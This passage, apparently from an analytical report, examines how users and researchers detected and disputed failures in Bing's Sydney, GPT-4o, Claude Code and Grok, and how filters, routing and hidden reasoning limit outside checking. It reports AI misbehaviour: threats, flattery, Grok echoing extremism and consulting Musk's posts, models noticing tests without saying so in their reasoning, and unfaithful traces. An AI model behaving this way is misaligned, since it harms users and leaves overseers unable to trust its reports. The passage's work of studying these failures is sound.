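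Whether Anthropic hid anything depends on the change. It knew from its own tests that lowering the default effort reduced intelligence somewhat, and it announced the change, though many users thought it did so too quietly. It apparently did not know about the deletion bug until users complained, and it then took more than a week to find the cause. It also seems to have missed the harm from the word limits because its first tests were too narrow. None of this suggests that the company found a fault and covered it up. Cherny's early replies are better described as interpretive denial, since he accepted that people were seeing changes but disputed what they meant, and on present evidence he was at least partly wrong.

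Some users and competitors suspected instead that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened the product to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it has denied ever degrading its models on purpose. The suspicion had some basis, because lower effort does use less computing power. Lower effort also makes the tool faster, which is the reason the company gave. Users can measure the decline, but they can't tell from their measurements which motive was behind it.

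### Why the delays differed

The delays differed mainly because users needed different amounts of evidence to be sure that something was wrong. One threatening reply from Sydney was enough, because nobody expects a search engine to threaten them. A programmer whose tool fails on a difficult task can't tell from that one failure whether the tool has become worse, since it sometimes failed before.

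Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programming tool completes 80% of a user's tasks and a change reduces this to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test, the user would need results from about 2,900 tasks before the change and 2,900 after it. At ten tasks a day, collecting these would take more than nine months on each side. If the success rate fell to 60% instead, about 80 tasks on each side would be enough. This helps explain why the people who measured Claude Code were heavy users with detailed records.

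Averages can also hide a severe problem from the company. For example, a bug might affect only sessions that have been left idle, which make up 5% of the total, and cut their success rate from 80% to 40%. The rate across all sessions would fall only to 78%, which might look like ordinary variation, but a programmer who often returns to old sessions after lunch would find the tool half as reliable in them. The company and the programmer could then disagree in good faith. The company could find the bug by comparing idle sessions with the rest, but only if someone thought to do so.

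The three faults in Claude Code started on different dates and affected different groups of users, so complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but had trouble telling the reports from normal variation in feedback. The GPT-4o update was easier to notice. A single flattering answer may seem harmless, but the update changed the chatbot's tone for a vast number of people within two days, and they could compare their experiences the same weekend.

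The long delay in Sydney's case has a different cause. Gupta's evidence was as striking as most of what appeared in February, but by then the audience had changed. The new Bing had launched with great publicity, and its early users included journalists and bloggers with large followings. Microsoft gave its first explanation three days after the *Avatar* conversation and 84 days after Gupta's complaint. When a failure is obvious from a single reply, the number of people paying attention may matter more than the quality of the evidence.

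The fixes also differed in how much the companies had to know about the cause. OpenAI could go back to an earlier model before it knew why the new one flattered people. Microsoft could shorten every conversation. Anthropic could restore the old effort setting, but it had to find the deletion bug before removing it. Soon after fixing both, Anthropic introduced the word limits, so a user who complained in mid-April that the tool was still bad might have been describing a new fault.

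### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Most of what is known about the causes comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and each had reason to present its failures as honest mistakes. A weak test or an engineering bug damages a company's reputation much less than a decision to sell a worse product.

Some of the companies' statements are more believable because they are embarrassing. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by revealing that it had overruled its expert testers, and Anthropic volunteered that its own tests had shown Claude to be slightly less intelligent at medium effort. Outsiders can check some details, such as the default setting in a given version of Claude Code, but not whether Anthropic's employees really missed the deletion bug or whether the three changes caused the whole decline.

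Laurenzo's analysis gives some reason to doubt that they do. The shift she measured began in late February, before the earliest change in the postmortem, which dates from 4 March. Cherny had mentioned another change, introduced in early February, that let the model set how much it reasoned about each task. The postmortem does not cover that change. It may have had no effect on quality, and Laurenzo's starting date may be imprecise. Finding out would require comparing sessions from January, February and March, and only Anthropic has the complete set.

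## What companies can still dispute after a failure is public

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all eventually accepted that their users had seen something real, and the dispute shifted to why it had happened and how much it mattered. The same has happened repeatedly with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. People summon Grok by tagging its account under a post on X, so strangers can read the request and the answer and see when each was posted. xAI can delete a reply, leaving only screenshots that might be fake, but by then many people may have read the original. xAI did not deny that Grok's best-known failures had happened.

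It could still dispute the cause, the frequency, who was responsible and whether its fix worked.

| Dispute | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The instructions, code and model running at the time, and tests that change one of them at a time | The company |
| Frequency | A random sample of answers, and the total number of answers | Anyone who can collect a public feed; only the company for private chats |
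| Responsibility | What the user typed, and what the company knew and decided beforehand | Outsiders often have the first; the company has the second |
| Whether the fix works | The same requests, before and after, in every version of the product | Outsiders in part; the company in full |

### Two rogue edits

In February 2025, X users asked Grok to name who spread the most misinformation and to show its reasoning. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once, but by the morning of 23 February Grok was naming Trump again.

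Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025). He also said that Musk had no part in it (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

Users could find the line because xAI deliberately left its system prompt unprotected, a policy that Babuschkin defended in remarks quoted by The Independent. His confirmation showed that the chatbot had not made the line up. This settled the immediate cause within days, but the public has only his word for who wrote the line and who knew about it. The prompt's edit history, with the names of the author and any reviewer, would have settled that too.

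Another change from the same month fits both his account and a less flattering one. Grok had been telling users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Futurism's *Get Grokked* found that xAI had responded by adding a line to the prompt telling Grok to say that an AI is not allowed to make that choice. An employee who had seen this could easily have thought that another line protecting the same two men would help. A critic could equally say that the employee was following the company's culture.

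On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, according to xAI, this person had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks, a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and a public copy of its system prompts.

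The posts support part of xAI's explanation. Somebody who asks about a pitcher's pay is not trying to provoke a speech about South Africa, so user manipulation is a very unlikely cause. If all the conversations shared an instruction, one would expect the same subject to turn up under unrelated questions. But nothing on X could show whether the change was unauthorised, since that depends on xAI's internal rules and on who approved it. If the explanation is true, it also reflects badly on the company, because one person could rewrite what Grok told the public without anybody stopping them, three months after a similar incident.

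That month Grok also said it was "skeptical" that about six million Jews died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported at the time that xAI had not said whether the 14 May change was responsible. But American legislators later wrote that the company had blamed an unauthorised modification for this answer too. An instruction about one political topic would not obviously affect an answer about another. xAI could have tested the connection by asking the same question with and without the altered prompt.

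### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler, linked people with Jewish surnames to anti-white activism and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and suspended Grok's replies that evening.

Over the next few days, xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, blamed the failure on several things. On 8 July, Grok's account posted that, thanks to X's millions of users, xAI could quickly "identify and update the model", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager "to be manipulated". Late on 11 July, xAI apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and blamed a software update. On 12 July, Musk wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that he had spent hours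 trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

The apology is the most detailed of these accounts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some code that ran before the chatbot, which accidentally brought back a set of old instructions for 16 hours. xAI then removed parts of the instructions to see what changed, and identified three lines as the main causes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and reflect that in its response, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said these lines together led Grok to echo whatever extremism was already in a thread.

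Outsiders could check some of the timing. If the faulty update began at 11 p.m. in California on 7 July and lasted sixteen hours, it ended at 6 p.m. the next day in New York, about when Czopek reports that Grok's account began to disown the posts. The starting time is a stricter test. Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'*, lists remarks about Hollywood's "Jewish executives" among the output that followed Musk's 4 July announcement. If Grok posted any of that output before the update began, the update can't explain it.

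xAI also stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". That is probably true of the change the company made, since it altered instructions and left the model alone. It doesn't follow that the model played no part. What a chatbot writes depends on both, and many models might follow an instruction to be blunt and engaging without praising Hitler. Removing the three lines shows that they mattered for this model. To show that the model didn't matter, xAI would have to give the same lines to other models and get the same result. Outsiders can try a rough version of this, because xAI published the lines, but they lack the rest of the old instructions and the code that fed X threads to the chatbot. Musk's remark about garbage in the foundation model suggests that he, at least, thought the model contributed.

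Ha reports that the historian Angus Johnston called xAI's and Musk's explanations "easily falsified" and objected to the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok. Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references came without prompting. A public feed can settle this, because a single thread in which Grok was the first to write something bigoted shows that it wasn't always echoing users.

On 21 July, 14 senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). That many repetitions make a one-off accident very unlikely, although calculating a rate would require the total number of replies Grok posted in that hour. Only xAI could answer most of their questions. They asked what tests it ran before an update, whether any of these covered antisemitism,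 and whether it had seen warning signs before the May and July updates and released the updates anyway. The last question matters most for blame, and users could not answer it however many posts they saved.

### What a published prompt can show

In May, xAI promised that the public would be able to review "every prompt change", as quoted by IT-Online. By July, it was publishing its system prompts on GitHub. The July failure was an early test of how much publishing them helps.

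Grok's public prompt helped outsiders at first. Over the holiday weekend, xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The Verge had reported the new lines by 7 July, the day before the worst posts, so outsiders had a plausible cause before most of them had seen the failure. That almost never happens when a chatbot's prompt is secret.

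But xAI blamed old instructions that had come in through a different piece of code, not the lines in the public file. If that is correct, people who read the file on 8 July were looking at instructions that hadn't caused the failure. The public lines may instead have caused it, or both sets may have contributed. Nobody outside xAI could tell which.

An outsider can check an explanation against a published prompt only if they know that the file was complete and matched what the company was running at the time. An employee who changes the live prompt at night, as somebody apparently did in May, does not have to update the public copy. xAI could reduce this problem by generating the public copy automatically from the live system, or by letting an outside auditor compare the two. Even then, the prompt would be only one of the things that shape an answer, and The Decoder pointed out that xAI still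 disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it had shaped the model's behaviour.

Published prompts have turned out to be better evidence of what a company wanted than of why a chatbot failed. When Virginia sued Musk's companies over sexualised images in November 2026, its complaint quoted xAI's published instructions. These told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. xAI can still dispute the purpose of these lines, but it can't deny writing them. This gives other developers a reason to keep their prompts private, and most already do.

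### Counting on a public feed

In December 2025 xAI let all users make and edit images with Grok. People began replying to women's photographs on X with requests to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results. On 31 December Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini, made with Grok. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

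Those totals come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis that used data from a company that collects X posts. The newspaper was one of at least three groups that sampled and classified Grok's images. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, had done so in the first days of January for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives sample figures from the third group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH).

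| Count | Images examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | An AI model classified them; a manual check of 100 agreed | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, then a manual check of a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
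| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

The gap between 41% and 65% comes mostly from different definitions. The Times counted only women and describes its estimate as conservative, while CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error explains little of the gap, because in a random sample of 20,000 it would rarely move a figure of 65% by more than one percentage point.

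Sampling error matters more for the rarest and worst images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone puts the plausible range at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photographs, or determined whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes further than the count can support when it refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. A court would have to decide how many met the legal definition. Some individual cases are serious regardless of the estimate. Bouchaud checked by hand and found 30 images of young women and girls, some very young, in bikinis or transparent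 clothing.

People can also introduce errors when they repeat figures. Indicator reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images in 24 hours. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing Bloomberg, gives as many as 6,700 an hour. The hourly figure is much closer to the later counts, since 1.8 million images in nine days is about 8,300 an hour.

Given these counts, despite their differences, xAI could not plausibly say that the images were rare. In 2024, Google could answer the glue and rocks screenshots with a figure from its own records that nobody else could check. In xAI's case, outsiders had both the sample and the total, and they published within weeks.

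They can do this only while they can collect the posts. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was pending when the Times published its count. X also refused a data request that the research group AlgorithmWatch made under a European law. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that other researchers have received the same refusal, word for word.

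### What nobody could count in the app

Grok also has its own app and website, where its output is private unless a user shares it. WIRED's *Grok Is Generating Sexual Content Far More Graphic Than What's on X* examined a cache of around 1,200 links to images and videos, along with others that Google had indexed or people had posted on a pornographic deepfake forum. Some of the videos were violent, and many were far more explicit than anything Grok had posted on X.

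This evidence shows that people were using the app to produce such material, but not how often. People who share a link to a pornographic video, or post it on a forum, are not typical users. The same applies to the about 2,000 conversations that AI Forensics analysed for *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the overwhelming majority of which contained nudity or sexual activity. If the app made ten million images that month, the cache could contain most of the sexual material or only a small fraction of it. Only xAI could take a random sample to find out. The company could therefore most easily dispute the scale of the more explicit material.

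In a similar but much more trivial case in August 2026, some users of Grok's website received paragraphs of meaningless text, and complaints filled the chatbot's Reddit community. Syzov (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, wrote that the reporters could not reproduce the fault and that Grok's account on X was unaffected. That account called the problem a rare, temporary glitch and pointed to a status page that listed no incidents.

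The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed the reassurance about the service to xAI. But the company had not replied to TechCrunch, and the chatbot writes most of the posts on Grok's account, so it may have written this one. A language model has no obvious way to count the people who received gibberish, so in that case the word "rare" is not evidence. Readers also have to judge who wrote each of Grok's other apologies. Ha thought the one in July 2025 looked like an official statement.

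### "Users manipulated it"

In early January 2026, as the images spread, X's Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). xAI, now called SpaceXSI, later sued one of its own users over such images while facing lawsuits about them itself, as Masnick and Bode record. In November the company said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Musk had made the same kind of argument about a different failure in July 2025, when he described the chatbot as over-compliant.

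Companies can sometimes fairly respond that users manipulated the chatbot. According to IBTimes UK (2026), in August 2026 users exploited a loophole involving the biographies on their X profiles to make Grok post offensive messages, including an accusation against Musk. People who plant text for a chatbot to repeat have more or less written the output themselves. The company still has a loophole to close, but the posts are poor evidence of what Grok would say to anyone else.

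Microsoft gave a similar answer about Bing's hostile replies in 2023. That answer fit the case of Deepa Gupta, who had sworn at the chatbot and threatened it, but not that of the user who had asked about the film *Avatar*. Readers could tell the difference because they could see what each user had written.

One way to test a company's claim that users manipulated its chatbot is to replace the user's message with an ordinary one and see whether the failure remains. The claim fails for the "white genocide" posts because the users' messages were already ordinary. The posts about Hitler are mixed. In one of the most quoted, a user had invited the response by asking which historical figure would best deal with the supposed problem. But xAI's own apology weakens the defence even there, because the company admitted that it had instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. If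 users manipulated the chatbot, they did so through a weakness that xAI had created.

The defence that the user provoked the chatbot is weaker still for the images. The users who requested them did wrong, and police have arrested several people for using Grok to make images of child abuse. But AI Forensics found that short, plain requests worked without any tricks. Bouchaud found that when people tagged Grok in a reply, they were replying to somebody else's post 97.5% of the time. The women in the photographs had usually not been talking to the chatbot, so the defence doesn't apply to the people the images hurt.

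xAI and its users can both be at fault, so blaming the users does not clear the company. xAI can still dispute how much it knew and how much was deliberate. Virginia notes in its complaint that xAI advertised a "spicy mode" and argues that xAI declined to use safeguards that most major developers had built in. Vergnolle, citing internal documents, reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. xAI holds the internal messages and test results from before the December release, which would be better evidence on both questions than saved posts.

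### Whether the fix worked

On 8 and 9 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users. The following week, it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

The first measure would have made the figures look better even if Grok had not changed. AI Forensics found that paying, verified users had made 22% of image requests before it. If they carried on as before and everyone else stopped, the number of sexualised images would fall by 78%, but their share of the total would stay the same. The share is therefore a better test of a safeguard, and it did fall. About half of the images in AI Forensics' sample from late December showed people in minimal attire, and by 13–14 January fewer than 10% did.

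Grok's behaviour on X had partly improved. Conger and colleagues found that it now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and that some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts.

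The restrictions did not cover the app or the website. Virginia argues that X's January statements were false or misleading because users could still make the images there. The sentence about Grok's X account may have been accurate about that account, but a reader who didn't know that the app had separate rules could easily have taken it as a promise about Grok in general.

Later reports suggest that the problem continued. In April, after an NBC report, X's safety team said it prohibited users from generating explicit deepfakes without consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes how WIRED found such deepfakes still on Grok's website in June. They disappeared soon afterwards. WIRED's finding doesn't strictly contradict X's statement, because a tool can still do what the rules prohibit. Reuters tested Grok more directly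 and found that it still made sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited that result in October.

Journalists can run such tests with photographs of themselves or willing colleagues, but not with images of children. SpaceXSI describes attempting to create this material as a serious crime, and an outsider who did so to test the safeguard could face prosecution. So the public depends on the company's word, or on authorities with the legal power to check, for the worst category of failure.

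### What regulators have settled so far

Governments reacted within days. France opened an investigation on 2 January 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, Britain's communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. Some of the bans ended after the company added safety measures, according to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). The threat of losing a market probably did more than the outside counts to bring about those measures, but the counts gave governments specific figures to act on.

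Decisions about legal responsibility have been much slower. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In October it began deciding whether X had met its duties on illegal content, but it had not yet ruled.

The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, even though X had built it into the platform. AI Forensics noted that X did list generative AI in general as a significant source of risk. A separate European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week as Vergnolle's article.

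Virginia and Oregon sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November, with Virginia seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that New Mexico sued on 1 December, also citing consumer protection law. The state named Musk personally as well as his companies and, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026), alleged that they had ignored warnings, including some from staff.

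If staff did warn the company, there should be messages or documents that prove it, and these would help show what the company knew before the images spread. The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on journalists' investigations, so much of what they allege was already public, but courts can order companies to hand over internal records. The Commission has ordered X to preserve its documents and data about Grok, though only until the end of 2026.

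## How developers limit what users can observe

Outsiders could count Grok's images in January 2026 because Grok had posted them on X, where anyone could collect them. Most chatbots answer in private, and their developers can also limit what the user sees. Few of these limits are meant only to keep secrets. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent protects people, but it also stops outsiders from learning that the model would explain it without the filter. A company's reason for adopting a measure is therefore a poor guide to how much the measure hides.

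| Measure | What it removes from view | Usual reasons | Effect on outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and conversation limits | The bad answer itself | Safety | Nobody outside can tell whether the model underneath still fails |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Evidence of the cause | Protection from copying, safety | Outsiders see what the chatbot answered but have to guess why |
| Routing | Which model answered | Safety, cost | Tests may measure the wrong model |
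| Deliberate, unmarked weakening of answers | The fact that the company intervened | Safety, keeping the filter hard to evade | Users mistake the result for an ordinary error |
| Unannounced updates and withdrawals | Which version answered, and later the version itself | Speed, cost, repairs | Nobody can repeat an old test |

### Filters that block or erase an answer

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), filters sometimes miss dangerous requests, so the company deliberately sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless. It made this safety margin larger than ever for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered the filter, but the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

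Some filters act only after the answer has begun to appear. During Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing in 2023, the chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, and then a generic error message replaced the text. Anyone who hadn't captured the screen in those few seconds would have had no evidence. Microsoft later limited conversation length, which prevented sessions that long.

A filter can make a model look much safer than it is. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 10,000 risky requests, and a filter stops 99% of those answers. Users then see one dangerous answer per million risky requests, the same rate as if the developer had made the model itself 100 times safer. But anyone who uses the model without the filter still gets one per 10,000. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, runs on the same trained model as Fable 5 but lacks some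 of the safeguards. Public use of Fable 5, however widespread, therefore reveals little about how Mythos 5 responds to requests about hacking or biology.

A new system prompt can hide a weakness in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, and planned to improve the training of future models. The fault mostly disappeared from claude.ai, but programmers who build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so their users could still encounter it.

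OpenAI's filters can also produce different results for two people who send the same words. OpenAI runs extra automated checks on some requests to GPT-5.6 about cybersecurity or biology. If an answer fails a check, the user sees the notice "This content can't be shown". A person who has recently sent many risky requests may face these checks on every request, on any subject. Their activity in the programming tool Codex can also affect how ChatGPT handles their requests.

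People who test safeguards send many risky requests, so they are more likely to set off the account-wide checks. If a tester reports a block and another user reports an ordinary answer, both could be telling the truth. OpenAI may also temporarily limit programmers' direct access to its models while it reviews suspicious activity, and it acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research. It has a program that gives approved professionals easier access, but testers who use it see a different product from the one the public uses.

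### What reasoning traces reveal

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, and some users asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or the Palestinians. The app displayed part of the model's reasoning, which included a search of X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject. The one-word answer alone could not have revealed this search. Within days xAI confirmed the behaviour, explaining that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed Grok's instructions.

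The trace gave outsiders good evidence of a cause, which they rarely get. A model's description of its own motives may be wrong, but Grok had run the search, and other users could ask the same question and see whether it ran the search again. Without the trace, critics could have noticed only that Grok's opinions sometimes matched Musk's, and xAI could have called that a coincidence.

Most leading developers now withhold at least some of their models' reasoning text. OpenAI began the practice in September 2024, when it launched its first reasoning model, o1, and showed users a summary instead of the raw trace. Its stated reasons included user experience and competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the model's reasoning without first training the model to write presentably, and it didn't want to show users unpolished and possibly objectionable text.

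The commercial reason for hiding reasoning traces is to hinder distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the researcher Nathan Lambert hypothesizes that reasoning traces are unusually effective for this because the new model learns from them how to work through a problem as well as what to answer. If he is right, a company that published its traces would give competitors some of the benefit of its training.

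| Developer | What users can read of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its current guide for programmers offers a summary or, by default on the newest models, nothing |
| OpenAI | Summaries, under the policy it adopted in 2024 |
| Google | Summaries, which replaced the fuller traces of its Gemini models in May 2025 |
| xAI | In 2025, Grok 4's app showed steps such as its searches |
| Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek | The full text, for anyone who downloads the model and runs it |

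A summary of the reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the trace itself when the cause of a failure is in dispute, because the model that writes the summary may leave out the sentence that matters. Hiding the trace also makes it easy for a company to answer people who try to measure a decline. When programmers inferred in early 2026 that Claude Code was reasoning less, Anthropic replied that it had only changed what it displayed.

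Even a complete trace can omit what led the model to its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions along with a hint at the answer, such as a note attributed to an authority. They selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's answer and checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so about 25% of the time, and those of DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. A reader of the other traces would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but no sign that a hint had prompted it.

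Newer models have the same weakness. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, or considered how someone would grade it, without writing this down. Its reasoning text was also denser and had more jargon than that of earlier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that every deceptive action Anthropic found had left some sign in the reasoning trace. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much deception Anthropic missed. Traces are therefore more useful for proving that something influenced an answer than for ruling it out.

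Some influences on an answer come from outside the conversation. OpenAI has a model write short notes, called safety summaries, when a ChatGPT user mentions something that might matter in a later crisis. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. This could save a life, because a question about medicine doses is more worrying if the user has previously mentioned suicide. But another user who repeats only the later question won't have those notes on their account, so ChatGPT may give them a different answer.

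### How users found ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025 many ChatGPT subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some of their replies seemed to come from another model. OpenAI had given some warning on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), where it wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It gave the example of a conversation in which its system detected "signs of acute distress". It explained that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

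The Decoder reported that users then identified a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not mentioned in its 2 September announcement. One user documented the switch to this model, and others got similar results. In a technical review, a user named Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered the switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. A second model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", appeared to handle requests for things that might be illegal.

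In a response that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI was testing a new safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics". The system routed each message separately, so ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation and then switch back. ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked".

OpenAI had not lied in its announcement, which gave acute distress as just one example. But many readers would have expected the system to intervene only in emergencies, and users' tests suggested that it intervened much more often. Users also had to suspect that the model had been switched before they would think to ask. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying customer writes that OpenAI's support staff described the switching as a safety test, but still suspects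 a bug. Another user, in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, asks why the words "GPT-5 used" had appeared, so at least some people saw a label. The history that ChatGPT users can download also lists the model behind each message, so a patient user can check afterwards.

Some subscribers objected to the switching itself. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". But OpenAI had a good reason to override their choice. GPT-4o's flattery had caused alarm that spring, and a person in crisis may struggle to choose a safer model.

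Routing can protect users but mislead researchers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model responds badly to 10% of messages from distressed people and a stricter model to 1%, and that a router sends 80% of these messages to the stricter model. The overall rate of bad replies falls to 2.8%. A researcher who believes the older model wrote every reply will conclude that it fails 2.8% of the time, not 10%. If the router works poorly in another language, people who write in that language will get bad replies at a rate much closer to 10%.

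The routing also changed quickly. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) said the company would send these conversations to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a model that doesn't reason, because that was faster. Anyone who had tested the September system would have had to repeat their tests.

Programmers have a better chance of catching a switch because their tools often keep logs. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, describes a case from 12 February 2026. A Codex subscriber who had chosen the new model GPT-5.3-Codex found that it had suddenly become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's logs and found an entry naming GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered, which was harder to dismiss than an impression that the tool felt different. The cause was apparently a bug in OpenAI's system for detecting hacking,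 which had flagged innocent users.

OpenAI's notices have since become clearer, at least for suspected hacking and biological risks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells the user that a request needs extra checks and may offer to retry it with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user can decline, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models silently. The promise does not cover the routing of emotional conversations. For those, Turley had said only that ChatGPT would name the model when asked.

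### Claude Fable 5's invisible safeguard

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users that certain requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users would see a notice each time this happened. Filters checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of sessions had no switch.

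Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a different kind of safeguard. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage and credited Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Anthropic had decided to make Fable 5 less useful for frontier model development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. The company wrote that the restriction "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less well, rather than hand them to another model.

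Anthropic listed three ways it could weaken the answers. It could change the prompt before the model processed it. It could use steering vectors, which are patterns of numbers that push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of its values or a small addition to it.

Anthropic said the measure was for safety, because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some people to ignore them. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

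The measure could have affected the organisations concerned much more than that average suggests. If they made up 0.1% of all organisations, sent 0.1% of the traffic and received all of the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. The true share was probably lower, because organisations that build AI models are likely to use Claude more than most. Even so, a few research groups could have encountered the restriction routinely.

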